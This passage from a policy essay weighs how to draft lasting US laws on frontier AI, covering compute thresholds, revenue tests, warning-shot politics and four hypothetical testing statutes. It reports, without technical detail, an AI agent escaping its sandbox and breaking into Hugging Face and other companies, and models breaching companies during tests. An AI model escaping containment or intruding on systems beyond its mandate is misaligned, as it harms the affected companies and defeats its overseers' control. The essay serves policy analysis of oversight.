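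In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and described the news as a serious problem for plans to control AI by monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the 10²⁶ threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one such model is enough. But the law requires developers to publish a report only for each new frontier model, so it would not require one for a highly capable model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a competitor might not.

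A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, more models exceed it, including some from developers that legislators never had in mind. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

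*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training became about six times more efficient each year. If that rate continues, a capability that first needs 10²⁶ operations will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later (10²⁶ ÷ 36).

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for a capability that first took 10²⁶ | Operations it would first have taken to match a model at the 10²⁶ line |
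|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

At this rate, the computing needed for the capability would fall below even the EU's threshold in about fifteen months. The estimate is uncertain, and a trailing company may not know the leading company's methods. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the capability would need just 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, about a ninth of the American threshold.

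Better algorithms make a compute threshold looser much faster than inflation made Dodd-Frank's $50 billion bank threshold stricter. But if a law automatically divided a threshold of 10²⁶ by six every year, the threshold would fall below 10²³ in less than four years, and the law would then cover many small developers.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill required a review at least every two years to decide "whether an increase is warranted". It also required the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, although these are the main reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency gains had left dangerous models below the threshold, the Under Secretary could have explained the problem on the department's website, but only Congress could have fixed it.

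The one-way rule reassures small developers that a regulator will not suddenly bring them under the law, and it suits a law meant to follow the few most advanced models, whose risks nobody yet understands. But the bill aimed to cover every model that presents a catastrophic risk, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after larger models are built.

### Why legislators still use compute

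There is a good case for using compute thresholds as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts, so they can prepare for the law's requirements or choose a smaller model.

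Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists criteria for the definitions that California's Department of Technology should favor, including how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A definition based on training compute does well on the first two. It does worse on the third than its defenders hoped, since public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, according to Kaplan.

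Wrongly covering a harmless model does little damage if the threshold triggers only light duties, such as publishing a report. Missing a dangerous model is much worse. The EU's approach has an advantage here because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Without such a power, a law does not cover any dangerous model efficient enough to stay below the threshold.

### Spending, revenue and ability

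Legislators have also tried financial tests. Revenue is easy to check, and California's threshold keeps most startups out of the stricter tier. But a revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory that has built a powerful model and not yet sold access to it. The July FRONTIER Act had the same gap despite its spending test, because a company had to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to count as a large developer. A company that spent $5 billion on AI development and had $40 million in revenue would not have counted.

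Spending is a closer measure of what matters than compute. A Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. Total spending is also harder to keep below a threshold than the size of one training run, because it includes failed experiments and staff. But the models a fixed spending threshold covers still change as computing becomes more efficient. If the computing for a model costs $1 billion today, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the cost to about $28 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

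Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach, because the worry is about abilities rather than budgets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A limit based on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage.

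Tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, avoid that problem but have others. A developer cannot run them until the model exists, so it cannot use them to learn in advance whether a law will apply. Testers may miss an ability that users later discover, and a developer that wants to stay outside the law has a reason not to look hard. Someone also has to choose the tests and update them as models change, which gives the regulator back much of the discretion that a number in the statute was supposed to remove.

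## Drafting an AI law after a serious incident so that it lasts

Many people who work on AI policy expect Congress to require tests like these only after a warning shot, meaning a serious but not catastrophic AI incident that makes legislators willing to act. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts, and gives Sputnik as a precedent. Less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the satellite in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's yearly budget had tripled. But these programs were easier to sustain than a testing law would be, because they gave money to schools and scientists, who then had a strong reason to defend them. A testing law would mostly impose costs on a few rich companies.

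### Who expects a policy window, and who doubts it

The political scientist John Kingdon thought that major change becomes possible when a problem is undeniable, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. The Option Space, a newsletter, uses his idea to explain why some disasters led to international agreements and others did not.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released little radiation and led to no treaty, though American regulators changed how they handled operator training and emergency planning. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 produced two binding conventions within five months. Its fallout had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft the conventions. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.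 By then a UN agency had built the framework for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases that caused the damage.

These are a few famous cases about treaties, so they are weak evidence about acts of Congress. Three Mile Island is the closest parallel because it changed domestic rules without killing anyone.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is much more skeptical. It lists eight conditions that an incident would have to meet. For instance, the incident must come early enough to matter, people must blame AI for it, and it must turn them against further AI development instead of persuading them to buy more AI for defense. The essay notes that governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, even though COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths. But the essay calls for a halt to the development of more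 capable general AI, which would require much more public anger than a law on testing.

Both sides want a policy ready before the incident happens. The doubters add that people should campaign for it now instead of waiting.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The attack was automated from start to finish, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models.

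Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a test, the agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, to escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. The agent also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company.

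The incident was sudden, and OpenAI's announcement made clear that AI had caused it. But it hurt no one physically, and the doubters had predicted some of the reaction. Nvidia and other companies formed an alliance to build open AI security tools and cited the breach as evidence that defenders needed them.

Members of Congress reacted within days. On July 21, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before release. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu and Moran's bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, 2026).

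They could move fast partly because they had text ready. Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, so his staff had presumably drafted most of it earlier, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft published in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had criticized that draft. He thought the July version was by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced, but that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

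He has been right so far. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, said he wanted to add explicit guidelines on containing models during tests and warned that the window for Congress to act was closing, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", but President Trump saw no role for Congress, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. By September 16, two months after the first disclosure, the window to pass anything before the midterm elections was "essentially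 shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The window for legislation stayed partly open because the incidents continued and the proposals became stronger. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking senators for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation and freedom for states to go further. In October, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supported a kill switch, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The three strongest bills appeared in November and December.

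Hashim and colleagues report that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. A law passed that year would therefore probably need both the support of a Democratic majority and Trump's signature. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI policy will last only if it is "written by both parties". The evidence is mixed. A law that both parties support should be less vulnerable to a change of power at the next election, but Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress amended laws sooner if they were passed under divided government.

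### One duty, drafted four ways

Suppose Congress wants outsiders to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before developers release them. The four drafts below are hypothetical, and no legislature has tried them. The predictions about them are based on Dodd-Frank's record, not on evidence about AI laws.

| Draft | Text in plain words |
|---|---|
| Delegated | The Commerce Department must write rules that require appropriate outside testing of powerful AI models before release. |
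| Self-executing | Starting next July, no company may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an outsider has tested whether it can help build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or escape its developer's control. The company must publish a summary of the results. |
| Hammer | The department must write a testing rule within a year. Whenever no valid rule is in force, the self-executing text applies. The department may make its rule stricter than that text through the usual process, but may loosen it only after publishing evidence that the new version would catch the same dangers. |
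| Hammer with fees and state enforcement | The same as the hammer draft, but large developers also pay the department a yearly fee set by a formula in the statute, and any state attorney general may sue a developer that breaks the law. |

The next table gives the likely result of each shock.

| Shock | Delegated | Self-executing | Hammer | Hammer with fees and state enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
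| Hostile administration | Little or no duty | Duty without federal enforcement | Duty without federal enforcement | States enforce the duty |
| Hostile majority using reconciliation | Duty survives | Duty survives | Duty survives | Duty survives, but the fees may not |
| Idle agency | No duty | Duty applies if testers are available | Default applies | Default applies, and states enforce it |
| New training methods | Agency can adapt | Duty misses dangerous models | Agency can adapt | Agency can adapt, with more money for experts |
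| Adverse court ruling | No duty if the rule falls | No duty if the text falls | Default replaces a canceled rule | Default replaces a canceled rule |

### A hostile administration

Under the delegated draft, hostile appointees could leave the rule unwritten, as six agencies did with bankers' pay, or write a weak one. When the consumer bureau cut back its small-business lending rule, it kept the data items that Congress had listed, which is the best reason to name the dangerous abilities in the statute.

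Naming them would not make anyone enforce the law. A commerce secretary could promise not to act against developers that skipped the tests, much as SEC staff disabled the rating agencies' new liability in a day. The hammer draft would require the department to publish evidence before loosening its rule, but that requirement would not prevent such a promise.

Letting states enforce the law would do more to help it last than funding it through fees, because an official who dislikes the law can leave the fee money unspent. States have already won in court against federal officials over the consumer bureau's funding.

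Officials could also argue about whether a change makes a rule stricter or looser. Replacing an old test of a model's hacking ability with a new one might do either. The statute could count removing any test as loosening, but regulators would then have to justify dropping even tests that had become useless.

### A hostile majority using reconciliation

A testing duty has little effect on the federal budget, so opponents probably could not repeal it through reconciliation under any of the drafts. The fees are more vulnerable to reconciliation, as the consumer bureau's funding was in 2025. A later majority could keep charging AI developers the fees but send the money to the Treasury, which would count as a saving.

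Developers should therefore pay for the tests directly. That money would never enter the federal budget, so the testing could continue even if the regulator lost its fees.

A majority could also use federal money to discourage states from enforcing the law. In 2025 Republicans wanted to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's reconciliation bill. The Senate Commerce Committee worried about the Byrd rule, so it required states to accept the moratorium to get certain broadband funds, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* named six Republican senators unhappy with the moratorium, and the Senate eventually removed it by 99 votes to 1.

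The same majority could cancel a recent testing rule under the Congressional Review Act if the president agreed, as happened to the consumer bureau's arbitration rule. That would end the testing duty under the delegated draft, but under either hammer draft it would restore the statutory default, so opponents would gain only if the canceled rule had been stricter.

### An idle agency

A statutory hammer, a default that takes effect if the department misses its deadline, gives developers a reason to want the department to finish its rule, provided the default is harsh enough. The EPA's record on hazardous waste suggests that a complete ban works much better as a default than extra conditions do. A ban on releasing untested models would be one of the harsher defaults.

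OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would create the opposite incentive. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the law would require testing by CAISI but let developers release a model if CAISI did not finish in time. Developers would therefore benefit from a slow agency. This is a realistic worry because, as Lau and colleagues report, CAISI's director left in July after three months in the job.

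The self-executing text has a different weakness because, like the rating agencies' liability, it depends on the cooperation of outsiders. If outside testers feared lawsuits and refused to work, no developer could legally release a powerful new model, and officials would come under heavy pressure to waive the law. The statute should therefore require CAISI to do the testing when nobody else will. Even then, Congress might postpone a ban that held up every new model, as the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses when the standards were late.

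### New training methods

The self-executing draft would be out of date almost immediately. As Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026, most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so this draft would not have covered them. Supporters could ask Congress to lower the threshold, but the gridlock that makes a statute hard to repeal also makes it hard to amend.

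The delegated draft does best here. The Commerce Department could replace an outdated compute threshold without a new law, as the CFTC did with LIBOR swaps. Under the hammer drafts, the department could also lower the threshold or add a test for a newly discovered danger. But if it did nothing, the default would stay as Congress or a regulator last set it, even if it had become outdated.

### An adverse court ruling

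Judges can cancel a rule because an agency explained it badly, as they did with the SEC's rule on shareholders' candidates for director. If that happened under the delegated draft, nothing would replace the canceled rule. With a default in the statute, the North Dakota judge would not have had to worry about canceling the debit-card rule.

A court could also strike down the default itself. A developer might argue, for example, that the duty to publish test results violates its freedom of speech. Congress can include a severability clause, which tells judges to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. The duty to test could then survive without the duty to publish. State enforcement would bring more lawsuits in more courts, making conflicting rulings more likely.

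The draft with fees and state enforcement would probably last longest if it passed, but each addition could lose votes, as the caps on bank size did in 2010. If sponsors had to give something up, the fees would be the smallest loss, because they are the easiest part to cut later and the default and state enforcement do not depend on them.

### The case against making it last

A law written in alarm may require the wrong test. For example, a duty to test models before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agent escaped during a test and relied partly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

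Outside testing might even have made such incidents more common. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Lau and colleagues, a "misunderstanding" with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that experts are concerned about the risks of testing itself. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who responded to the same incident by calling for "regular mandatory independent safety testing".

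Subramanyam's containment guidelines would address the cause more directly. But the main text of the FRONTIER Act came from a draft written before the incident. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack fell far below both thresholds. Romano made a similar complaint about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in which Congress adopted a rule prepared for a different problem.

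Outside testing may still be worth requiring, because the attack showed that these models had dangerous abilities. But legislators should be able to say which future harm a test is meant to prevent, and should not assume that it would have prevented the attack.

Requiring the wrong test does less damage if regulators can replace it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lasting law does 10 units of good a year if it requires the right test and 4 units of harm if it requires the wrong one. If *q* is the chance that Congress chose the right test, the law's average value is 10*q* − 4(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above about 29%. Now suppose regulators have an even chance of replacing a wrong test with the right one. A law that started with the wrong test would then be worth 3 on average (half of 10 minus half of 4), so the law would do more good than harm whatever the value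 of *q*. It is therefore much safer for a lasting law to require testing and let regulators change the tests than to fix the tests in the statute.

Another risk is that a weak law may block a stronger one. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have prevented stronger rules later. The gridlock model supports this fear, because a president or 41 senators who prefer a weak law already in place can block a stronger one. Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats worried that Republicans would rush through a bill of their choosing between the election and January.

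### Ways to keep the rules current

In its plans for 2026, LawAI emphasizes "radical optionality", meaning research and policies that keep options open while the future of AI is uncertain. That is a sensible aim for a law that may contain the wrong test, but hostile officials can use those options too. Khan notes that companies with the most technical knowledge can always try to influence an agency that updates its own standards. To limit this, Khan proposes that binding requirements go through notice and comment, with reasons for each change. The hammer drafts go further by requiring more evidence from the department to loosen a rule than to tighten one.

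Congress could also schedule regular reviews without the expiry date Romano wanted, so opponents could not win by blocking renewal. Every two years, for example, an expert panel could report which tests had found real dangers, and the department would have to adopt the panel's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing. If officials ignored the panel, the duty to test would continue, and outsiders could use the report in court if the statute clearly required a response.

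Another proposal would temporarily preempt state laws, so that companies face a single set of rules while Congress learns what works. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer supported a "learning period" moratorium on state AI rules and cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. That act began as a temporary ban, but Congress made it permanent in 2016. It shows that Congress can pass a moratorium, but it gives little reason to expect one to end, because a temporary ban that saves an industry money has well-organized defenders when it comes up for renewal.

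Whether federal tests exist before Congress displaces state laws matters more than how long the ban on state laws lasts. Khan warns that if the ban comes first, companies may face neither. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in the endorsements collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, asked for state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. A statute could do this by preempting state testing laws only while a valid federal testing rule is in force. If the regulator let its rule lapse, the state laws would return, which gives developers another reason to want a working regulator.

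Competing verifiers could update their methods faster than a regulator can change a rule. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks this makes the FRONTIER Act adaptive "in a way static rules never could". But a verifier that a developer can replace has the same reason to be lenient as the credit rating agencies had.

The remedy is to have developers pay for testing without choosing the tester. Congress left the SEC to design such a system for credit rating agencies, and the SEC never did. An AI statute should therefore specify how testers are assigned, such as by a random draw among qualified testers. This would be easy to run with about five frontier developers, though there may be too few qualified testers for a meaningful draw.

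### Where finance is a poor guide

Many Dodd-Frank rules took years to write, but the banks they applied to were still much the same when the rules were finished. AI developers may change their methods several times while a regulator is still reading comments. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act "a very, very long wait", although the consumer bureau took thirteen years to finish its lending-data rule. Estimates based on how long financial rules lasted will therefore probably overstate how long AI rules will last.

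Regulators can also measure a bank's capital in dollars, however imperfectly, but Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Definitions alone can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later regulators had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A self-executing provision is much harder to write when its key terms have no accepted meaning.

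The politics may be more favorable than in finance. In Coffee's cycle, a crash is followed by several quiet years in which voters lose interest, while AI incidents could keep coming and create new chances to pass reforms. But people could also get used to the incidents, which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls "frog boiling". Some of the industry's own staff also want more oversight, and they have organized in a way that bankers did not in 2010. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

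AI also differs from banking in that the harm done while a rule is lapsed can be harder to undo. If regulators let a bank run down its capital, a later regulator can make it raise more, and the government can usually repay insured depositors if the bank fails first. But if a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download while the testing rule is suspended, no regulator can get the copies back.
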